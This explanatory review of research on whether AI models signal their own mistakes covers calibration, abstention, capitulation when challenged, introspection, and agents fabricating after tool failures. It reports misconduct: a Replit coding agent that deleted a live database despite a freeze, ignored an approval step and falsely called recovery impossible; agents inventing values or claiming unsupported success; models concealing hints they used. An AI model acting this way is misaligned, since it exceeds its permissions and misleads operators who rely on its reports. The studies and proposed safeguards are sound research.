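The two best models tied on the Brier score, but Opus 4.6 improved much more over a baseline of giving the same confidence every time, so its individual confidence ratings were more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were no better than that baseline, and Flash-Lite's were worse. Flash-Lite nearly always gave either about 25% or more than 80%, and it was overconfident on the spatial and recall questions.

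ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, the 0.1875 that a model would score by guessing at random and stating 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse than this, including Opus 4.1. But that baseline belongs to a model with an accuracy of 25%, and a more accurate model can miss it while still giving informative numbers, as Opus 4.1 did.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, close to the best models, but one volunteer's score is weak evidence about people in general. The mixture of questions probably also makes the models look better than they are, because recognising that nobody could know the colour of the kiosk is easier than noticing a slip in one's own arithmetic. An operator whose questions are all of one kind should expect less separation.

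In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it did not, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.714). The 50% cutoff excluded conjectures that the model thought hopeless, which should make the remaining ones harder to rank.

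Other results are weaker. *Pinocchio* (2026), which describes a separate program for estimating whether a language model's answer is correct, reports AUROCs of only 0.569 to 0.645 for the stated confidence of three models. It also reports many answers, all of them wrong, for which the stated confidence was 100% but the program estimated less than a 1% chance of being right.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

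A model that can estimate its chance of error when asked may still answer when that chance is high. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing push models to do this. Some false statements arise because the model can't distinguish them from facts. For example, its training text may contain nothing that separates the true date of an obscure person's death from other plausible dates. Such errors persist, they argue, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

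When a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the best strategy under such scoring is never to abstain. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average −0.8 points, and guessing would score better than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for false statements.

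Training experiments support the argument. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that gives full marks on short factual questions for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty. Before training, the open model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained. Afterwards, it abstained on 27.5% of the questions in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

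Out of 1,000 questions, the untrained model would get about 494 right and 506 wrong if it attempted them all, while the trained model would get about 442 right and 283 wrong. Training therefore removed about 223 wrong answers and 52 right ones. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

The trained model still attempted most of the science questions, even though full marks for uncertainty would seem to make constant abstention the best policy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstention shifted the balance between wrong answers and correct answers lost to abstention. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions, which found that training in reasoning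 can make models worse at abstaining and lead them to answer confidently instead.

A language model may refuse to answer for reasons other than doubt. In the *ConfidenceBench* test, GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time. Across the models tested, most such failures came on the word-recall questions, usually because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

### What an apology is worth

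Many admissions of error come only after a user objects. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average. The question contains no information about the answer, so any evidence of a mistake has to come from the model's reaction.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and, when challenged, apologises for 90% of its wrong answers and 75% of its right ones. An apology is then only 1.2 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one (0.90 divided by 0.75), so it barely raises the chance of an error, from 20% to 23%. If the model stands by its answer, the chance falls to 9%, which is a more useful signal than an apology.

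*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) reports that OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, answered 59% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize". Of every 100 answers, 41 were wrong and 80 were followed by a concession, so at least 39 of those concessions followed correct answers. A concession could therefore raise the chance that an answer was wrong from 41% to 51% at most.

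The model changed only about a fifth of its right answers, so it often apologised and then repeated its earlier answer. A changed answer might reveal more than the apology. Lee and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

| Model and setting | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
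| A small Qwen model (*No Usable Linear*) | 41.8% | 12.5% |
| A small Llama model (*No Usable Linear*) | 43.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, replies of up to 96 tokens (Lee) | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, replies of up to 1,024 tokens (Lee) | 13.6% | 43.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B, replies of up to 1,024 tokens (Lee) | 19.7% | 33.7% |

These figures show whether a user gains by accepting the model's second answer. They don't give the exact likelihood ratio of a change, because a model can also replace one wrong answer with another. Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it gives up and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy then changes by:

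(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the break-even point is 76%. Its initial accuracy was below that, at 66%, and the challenge raised it by 5.7 percentage points. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, which often cut off the model's reasoning, the challenge lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, though that change could have been due to chance. The small Qwen model in the first row has a break-even point of only 23% and was right about 80% of the time, so challenging every answer would have lowered its accuracy to about 49%.

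The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a bare challenge to improve its accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, a challenge helps only if the model corrects its wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons its right ones.

Larger models differ from one another just as much. Huang and Zhang tested six commercial models on arithmetic problems that asked whether a counter would exceed a threshold after a number of rounds. When a user mildly disputed the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It usually redid the calculation, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer.

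Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite when a user stated the contrary answer with fair confidence. It gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, and 98% of its replies without visible working switched to the user's answer. On these problems, a retraction by Sonnet 4.6 was strong evidence of a mistake, while one by Haiku 4.5 was, if anything, slight evidence that the original answer had been right.

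A model's written reasoning is a useful clue, but its final answer may not follow from it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models whose written reasoning stayed correct under repeated pressure while their final answer changed to a wrong one. In that case, the user would do better to trust the reasoning than the retraction.

A plausible argument for a wrong answer can also mislead a model. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong options, then showed each model its own arguments after it had answered correctly. With reasoning modes switched off, the models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and 30.4% when the prompt disclosed that the model had written the argument.

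A model that keeps its answer when challenged is not necessarily right either. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models also stick to their first answer against contrary advice. Some models can review their answers selectively. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical images, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected wrong answers on a second look without visibly making right ones wrong, whereas GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and gained less than three points overall.

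These rates depend on how the user objects and how the model was trained. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that models adopted the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the user stated it than when the user only expressed doubt. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Before that training, the models mostly kept their right answers when asked "Are you sure?", but afterwards they gave up more than half of the answers they had held with low confidence. Developers apparently add the readiness to apologise, probably without intending to.

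### The Replit database

An incident in July 2025 shows that an AI tool's admission of error can mix true and false statements. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an AI coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes.

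When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted that it had run commands without authorisation, "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," it wrote. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the system back to an earlier state.

That last claim was false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, in which he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database, but that "the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts Lemkin recovered the data and the agent had been wrong.

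The agent's apology did not make any of the claims in its confession more reliable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, independently confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Lemkin could check the rollback claim, which concerned what Replit's system could do, by trying a rollback. The Stack quotes text about the rollback feature that lists database changes among the things it reverses, but the text refers to the development environment. The agent may therefore have had some basis for doubting that a rollback would work on a live database, but it had no basis for being certain that it wouldn't.

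A frank admission of fault can make the rest of a message seem more candid. Here, believing the pessimistic part could have done the most harm, because a user who accepted it might have rebuilt the database by hand or given up on the data. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account.

Models also generate reports of checks they never made. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* describes two lawyers fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. This reassurance was as worthless as the agent's pessimism because neither was based on a check of the thing it described.

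### Can a model observe its own faults?

The claim about panic is harder to assess because it describes the agent's internal state. It would be evidence only if language models have some access to their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by *concept injection*, which means adding a pattern that represents a concept to a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes noticed and correctly named the concept. Some models could also distinguish their own earlier outputs from text that researchers had substituted, which a model would need to do to take responsibility for the right mistakes. Lindsey calls this introspective capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

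In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose a simpler explanation for the results. Every tampered state in Lindsey's experiment was also unusual, so a model that detected only that something was odd would have given the same reports. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Lindsey's models because researchers outside Anthropic have no access to those models' internal activity.

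This objection matters less for fault reports than for the debate about introspection. A model's report of tampering could indicate that something is wrong even if it gives the wrong cause, as the false GPS messages did on Qantas flight 72.

In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could predict these labels just as well from the input text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style survey, calls the overall evidence on whether a model is the best judge of itself mixed. One model, after special training, predicted its own behaviour better than an outside model could. But models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. If another system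 can predict a model's errors as well as the model itself can, an operator loses nothing by using a separate monitor.

A model's explanation of a mistake deserves even less trust than its report that one occurred. The survey describes experiments in which the correct answer came first in every example in the prompt. The models followed the pattern but gave other reasons for their choices. When researchers planted hints about the answer, the models used them but usually did not say so in their written reasoning. The Replit agent's "panic" may likewise be just the kind of explanation people give after an accident. A log of the commands it ran and the results it received would be better evidence of why it deleted the database.

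## Does a fault report survive when an AI agent passes the result on?

Operators who work through an AI agent often see neither a log nor the results the agent received. Suppose a bank employee asks an agent for a customer's account balance, and the database behind the account service has failed. The employee will learn of the failure only if the service detects it and reports it in its result, and the agent then recognises the report and mentions it in the answer.

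Sometimes a fault report never reaches the agent. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose date search returned at most 20 documents. The archive had 4,772 matches for the year 1920, but the search result began "Found 20 document(s)". The search had worked, but the code that turned its result into text did not include the limit in that text, so an agent that saw only the text could not know about the other 4,752 documents.

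### Signalled and unsignalled failures

In a *signalled* failure, the tool's response indicates that the call failed, for example because of a timeout. In an *unsignalled* failure, the response has a success status, but its content is missing, unusable or wrong.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents report after signalled and unsignalled tool failures. Its 1,024 questions covered 16 kinds of fictional internal system, such as banking, flights and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value that the agent could get only from one tool. The agent had to call the tool, and every call for a given question returned the same unusable result, so trying again could not help. The test used two types of signalled failure and six types of unsignalled failure, with 128 questions for each type.

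A second model gave each response one of four labels. In the examples below, the tool has returned the garbled text "#Zx!!" as an account balance.

| Label | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and gives the real reason | The account service returned something unreadable |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | The agent has no access to account balances |
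| Hedged | Gives a value with a warning | The balance seems to be #Zx!!, which may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is #Zx!! |

Sethi and colleagues call fabrications and unfaithful refusals "dishonest", whether or not the model intended to deceive. Their main analysis covers the 688 questions that asked for information the tool was supposed to provide. On the other 336, an agent could truthfully refuse because the tool did not offer the information requested.

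The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a short prompt to base its answer on the value the tool returned. It gave 97 dishonest responses (14.10%), all after failures that the tool did not signal.

| Failure | Status the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
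| Needed field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |

The two zeros cover 172 responses, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. With a neutral prompt, the model gave one dishonest response to each type of signalled failure.

The 45.3% may overstate the danger to an operator, because the fabrication label covers both invented values and repeats of the unusable text, and the percentages don't separate them. An employee who reads that the balance is "[REDACTED]" can see that something went wrong, but an invented balance of $4,182.30 looks normal.

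Only one of the 5,111 responses in the study was hedged. The models nearly always either withheld the value or gave it without a caveat, so the absence of a caveat did not indicate that the value was sound.

### A line that says OK or FAILED

The best remedy Sethi and colleagues found was an addition to the prompt. Before answering, the agent had to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and it had to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The share of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. When the prompt told the agent to check the result but gave it no FAILED option, 6.54% of responses were still dishonest.

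The researchers also examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, the software packages developers use to build agents. None included instructions for handling a tool failure. Adding the status line to three of the prompts helped, though less than in the main test. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

When an agent wrote FAILED in its status line, the rest of its response was an honest report more than 99% of the time. When it left out the status line, it fabricated an answer nearly half the time, so a missing line is also a sign of a fault. But every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would write FAILED above a usable result, or how far an operator should trust an OK.

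The evidence has other limits. Most of it comes from one model, although two gpt-oss models and a smaller Gemini model showed a similar pattern when tested with fewer prompts. The labels came from a model in the same family as the main one, and one person checked a sample of 30. The failures were simulated, so the overall 14.10% depends on an artificial mix of failure types.

In longer tasks, too, agents notice signalled failures more often than unsignalled ones. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced one fault into each of a series of multi-step tasks and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The six models did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a wrong value in the right format. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. Adding an instruction to check each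 result made no clear difference in the two Claude models tested.

### Partial data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, each with another route to the right answer if a tool failed. The tasks used real files, databases and a local web server. Four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) completed 2,100 runs with nine types of fault.

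Overall, 45.6% of runs ended with a correct answer, 37.1% with an honest failure and 17.3% with a fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least (5.5%) and the small Llama model most (25.9%). Partial data caused the most fabrications, at 38.3%, compared with 15.3% for denied permission and 6.1% for a locked database.

"Fabrication" here means any wrong or unsupported answer that the agent states as fact, a broader meaning than in the work of Sethi and colleagues. In one run, a file read returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. It had not invented anything, and its sum was right for the rows it had. The answer would still have misled the operator, because it was $16,750 too low and gave no sign of a problem.

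Agents rarely fabricated after repeated failed attempts. When a fault persisted and the error was visible, agents that tried the same call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. When the data were partial or malformed, agents seldom repeated the call. Adding an instruction never to fabricate helped with several explicit errors but not with partial data, presumably because the agents did not realise anything was missing.

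### Visible failures and ignored warnings

An agent may not tell the operator about a failure, even one it can see. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed and the model could see the failure. A typical failure was an attachment the model could not open. In 22.8% of responses, the model claimed a success it had no evidence for, and in 28.3% it supplied details it could not have known.

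Agents made these false claims of success mainly in response to two kinds of request. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% for forced-choice requests, which pressed the agent to pick an answer, and it was also high when the user wanted the failure concealed. It was near zero for requests that were neutral, urgent or suggested an expected answer. The tasks also differed between these groups, so the pressure may not explain the whole difference. Still, the near-zero rates make these results easier to reconcile with the 0.0% that Sethi and colleagues found, since their questions put no such pressure on the agent.

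A report with four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) cut false claims of success to 0.8%, compared with 9.3% for a general instruction to be transparent. Useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. As with the status line, all the tasks involved failures, so these results don't show how often the four-field format would make an agent withhold a good result.

Warnings were much less effective in a study of *APIs*, the interfaces programs use to request data from one another. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found that 11 of 15 public research APIs could fail without signalling it. When the researchers misnamed a filter, the chemical database ChEMBL ignored it, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, and marked the response as a success.

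For their main experiment, they asked agents how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. The catalogue's API had faults such as ignoring a condition, and it returned a plausible wrong number every time. The researchers' system, SilentGuard, tests each count with extra queries. For conditions A and B:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose 150 records are tumour samples. The number that passed quality control and the number that did not should add up to 150. If the API ignores the quality-control condition, it returns 150 for both queries, and the total of 300 reveals the fault even if nobody knows how many samples passed.

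The researchers then varied what happened after a count failed the test. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers in runs with a fault.

| Response to a failed test | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warning beside the number | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
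| Number visible, but the system rejects any count that has not passed the test | 8.8 | 31.5 | 34.0 | 36.1 |
| Number withheld, with the same rule (SilentGuard) | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The warnings did affect the open models. In an earlier version of the test, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. An operator would have had some reason to doubt those answers, but not the other 60%.

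SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. With the open models, correct answers in faulty runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. It also misses faults that leave the sums consistent. In 216 runs with six new types of fault, it released 94 counts, and 53 of them were wrong.

### Why an error code works better than a warning

Gemini 2.5 Flash reported every signalled failure honestly, but the open models gave wrong answers in 70.1% of runs despite a warning. The difference might be due to the wording of the signal, the type of fault, or the presence of a number that looked usable.

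The warning's wording matters a good deal. The plain warning marked the number as suspect but didn't offer the agent another answer. Adding permission to say "cannot be determined" cut the open models' wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. With similar permission but no warning, the rate was 73.3%, so these models needed both a reason to doubt the number and something else to report. Even with both, wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across the open models. Sol responded well to the warning alone.

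The type of fault seems less important. Agents noticed each of Kraishan's three explicit errors (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) about 91% of the time, even though the errors call for different responses. Kaynar and colleagues tested this more directly by making the same tool fail at the same place and changing only what it returned.

| Content returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
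|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Statement that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Removing the misleading data lowered the fabrication rate by 15.4 percentage points, and replacing the empty result with an explicit denial lowered it by only another 3.8. The share of honest failures hardly changed. Without misleading data to use, agents more often found another route to the right answer. The small Llama model was an exception, fabricating in 33% of runs even after a denial, while DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated.

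Other results also suggest that agents are more likely to pass on a bad value when it looks usable. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered web search results for 14 models. A wrong but plausible answer, such as a former German chancellor named as the current one, appeared in 68.0% of final answers, compared with 12.6% for an unrelated one, such as "11" for the chancellor's name.

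In Jeffries's archive, clearer wording greatly reduced unsupported claims about how many documents existed, because the new text gave the agents the true total to report. The clearer wording did little when a user asked for a scan number and the result contained only a document number. The agents gave an unsupported scan number in 94% of answers, even though the new text labelled the document number as a document number. They stated in only 7 of 120 answers that the result contained no scan number.

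The last two rows of the SilentGuard table come closest to isolating the effect of letting the agent see a failed number. In both, the system refuses to accept a count that has not passed the test, but wrong answers were far more common when the agent could still see the failed number. On the open models, about half of those wrong answers came from agents that kept sending new queries until one passed, then reported that count even though it answered a different question. The comparison isn't perfect, because SilentGuard also repeats the failed call and gives the agent a checklist.

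The conflict therefore seems to arise mostly because the warnings came with a value the agent could pass on and the error codes did not. None of these experiments tested this directly by pairing an explicit error status with a plausible number. The forced-choice results also show that an agent may claim success even without such a value if the user presses it for an answer.

### When one agent reports to another

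A signal that one agent has understood can still weaken when another agent takes over the work. In the bank example, "do not send the statement until the balance is confirmed" might become "the balance may need confirming". In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent found a condition that should have blocked further action and passed its work on. In summaries and plans, the condition repeatedly became a caveat that the next agent could mention and then ignore. When the researchers passed on the blocked status directly, it survived every time.

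Longer chains can make this worse. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that most of the loss in its chains came from agents summarising earlier summaries, and that writing each summary from the original record eliminated that loss. The agents were losing rules they had worked out. Fault signals may behave differently, but a single line about a failed query seems just as easy to drop.

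### What a clean-looking summary is worth

An operator can put more trust in a summary that mentions no problems when the tools signal their failures. Suppose 5% of tool results are faulty. With Kraishan's detection rates, if the agent raises no problem, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.6% for failures that produce an explicit error, but only to 2.9% for wrong values in the right format. The drop is smaller for wrong values because agents raised no problem with 41% of them and 73% of sound ones.

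The agent's final summary probably reports faults less often than these figures suggest, because Kraishan recorded what the agent wrote just after the tool result, and the agent might not repeat it to the user. Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer there, but still gave the user the wrong answer without a warning.

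An operator who can't inspect the tools can ask the agent to show more than its conclusion:

- The exact request and the original result, preferably copied by software so that the agent can't alter them. The request may reveal a mistake that the result hides. On nine public APIs with slightly wrong documentation, Dip and colleagues found that rejecting undocumented parameters cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%.
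- A status for each piece of data, with "failed" and "cannot be determined" as acceptable answers. The agent will probably write "OK" beside a plausible wrong number, so the line helps most with missing or unusable data.
- The limits of the search, such as how many records matched and how many the tool returned.
- A second query whose result would expose a mistake, such as the quality-control counts above.

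Having software run that second query is better than leaving it to the agent. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the test themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%.

Asking another AI model to check the summary doesn't help much if that model sees only the same tool text. Jeffries gave such checkers 46 false answers written by agents and asked whether they were correct. The checkers accepted 98% of the answers, but rejected all of them once given the missing facts, such as the true number of matching documents. Those facts have to come from outside the tool text. Even extra queries to the same API may not be enough, since SilentGuard caught only 2.8% of faults when the API was built to give consistent wrong answers.

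## What do people do when an AI tool says it is unsure?

A warning is useful only if the operator responds to it well. Language models' answers often include a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". People who accept fewer answers after a hedge aren't necessarily making better decisions, because they may be rejecting right answers along with wrong ones. A useful signal reduces how often people accept wrong answers by more than it reduces how often they accept right ones.

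Suppose a tool answers 200 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 right. Because each question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

| | Right answers accepted (of 100) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Correct final decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 90 | 70 | 120 |
| Indiscriminate hedge | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Selective hedge | 85 | 45 | 140 |

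The indiscriminate hedge cuts over-reliance from 70 cases to 50, but under-reliance rises from 10 cases to 30 and accuracy stays at 60%. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers that people accepted would conclude that this hedge worked. The selective hedge raises accuracy to 70%.

Whether a hedge helps also depends on which answers carry it. Let a be the share of hedged answers that are right, w the fall in acceptance of wrong answers and k the fall in acceptance of right ones. Accuracy on the hedged answers then changes by:

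(1 − a)w − ak

The selective hedge lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 25 points and of right answers by 5 points, so it raises accuracy as long as fewer than 83% of the hedged answers are right. If 90% of the hedged answers were right, accuracy would fall by two points.

### Random hedges that raised accuracy

The early evidence was encouraging. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from real Copilot in Bing responses. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

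One group saw plain answers. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Final answer matched the tool's | Final answer correct | Confidence in the tool's answers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
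| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not applicable |

Compared with plain answers, the first-person hedges significantly changed all three measures. The impersonal hedges moved them in the same direction, but those changes could be due to chance.

The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so participants couldn't use it to tell which answers to reject. They seem to have found out by checking. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The right answers could be found by searching, since the people without AI, nearly all of whom searched, did best.

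The hedges may have worked mainly as a general reminder to be careful, even with answers that weren't hedged. In the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones, which is not a significant difference. Both figures are well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges, though the comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate statistical models.

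The effect on individual answers also complicates the finding that impersonal hedges are weaker. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. The fall in the first-person group was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and not statistically significant.

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues looked at the tool's right and wrong answers separately. A first-person hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 56.4% to 48.0% and of right answers from 92.2% to 89.2%. An impersonal hedge lowered both by more, from 67.2% to 52.0% for wrong answers and from 94.8% to 83.1% for right answers.

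By the formula above, the first-person hedge helps when fewer than 74% of hedged answers are right, and the impersonal hedge helps when fewer than 57% are. Both conditions held in the experiment, where half of the answers were right. If people reacted the same way to a tool whose hedged answers were right 80% of the time, the first-person hedge would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points and the impersonal hedge by about 6 points. So a company with an accurate product can't assume that random or routine hedging would help its users.

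First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for plain answers. Most participants who saw hedges thought the system couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected the hedge was meant to avoid liability or make the system seem more human, which would give them less reason to check the answer.

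### How people judge a tool's confidence

The wording of a hedge can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". The rates are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "sure" is far too large for that.

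When an answer contains no hedge, people have to judge the tool's confidence from the rest of the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across several experiments, 301 participants read a question with a language model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

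Steyvers and colleagues compared the participants' estimates with the model's confidence on both calibration and discrimination. They called the differences the *calibration gap* and the *discrimination gap*. If both gaps are large, the model's confidence contains useful information about its likely mistakes that its explanations don't convey.

Participants tended to overestimate how often the answers were right when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This could weaken the effect of an "I'm not sure" that is followed by several paragraphs of fluent explanation.

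The researchers then produced nine versions of the explanations, combining three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. When the stated confidence matched the model's own, both gaps narrowed. Participants had little else to judge by, because many of the questions came from specialist subjects in which people without training score close to chance. But the experiment measured beliefs about the answers, and an operator who judges an answer more accurately may still have no better one to use.

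*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects on belief. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence indicator, source icons, both or neither. The indicators included labels, percentages and sentences, and the researchers set them to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

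People rated the accuracy of answers 3.77 out of 5 when the stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. In the percentage version, high meant 85% and low meant 30%. Anyone who took 30% at face value should have thought the answer more likely wrong than right, yet the average rating for low confidence was above the middle of the scale. The researchers found no sign that percentages had a larger effect than the other formats.

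This may be partly because people disagree about what "confidence" means. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to check it again. Several people changed their interpretation during the interview.

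Participants were also poor at recognising errors without help. They rated right answers only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, although one of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. The confidence indicators had no detectably different effect on right and wrong answers, so a "high confidence" label made both look more accurate by about the same amount.

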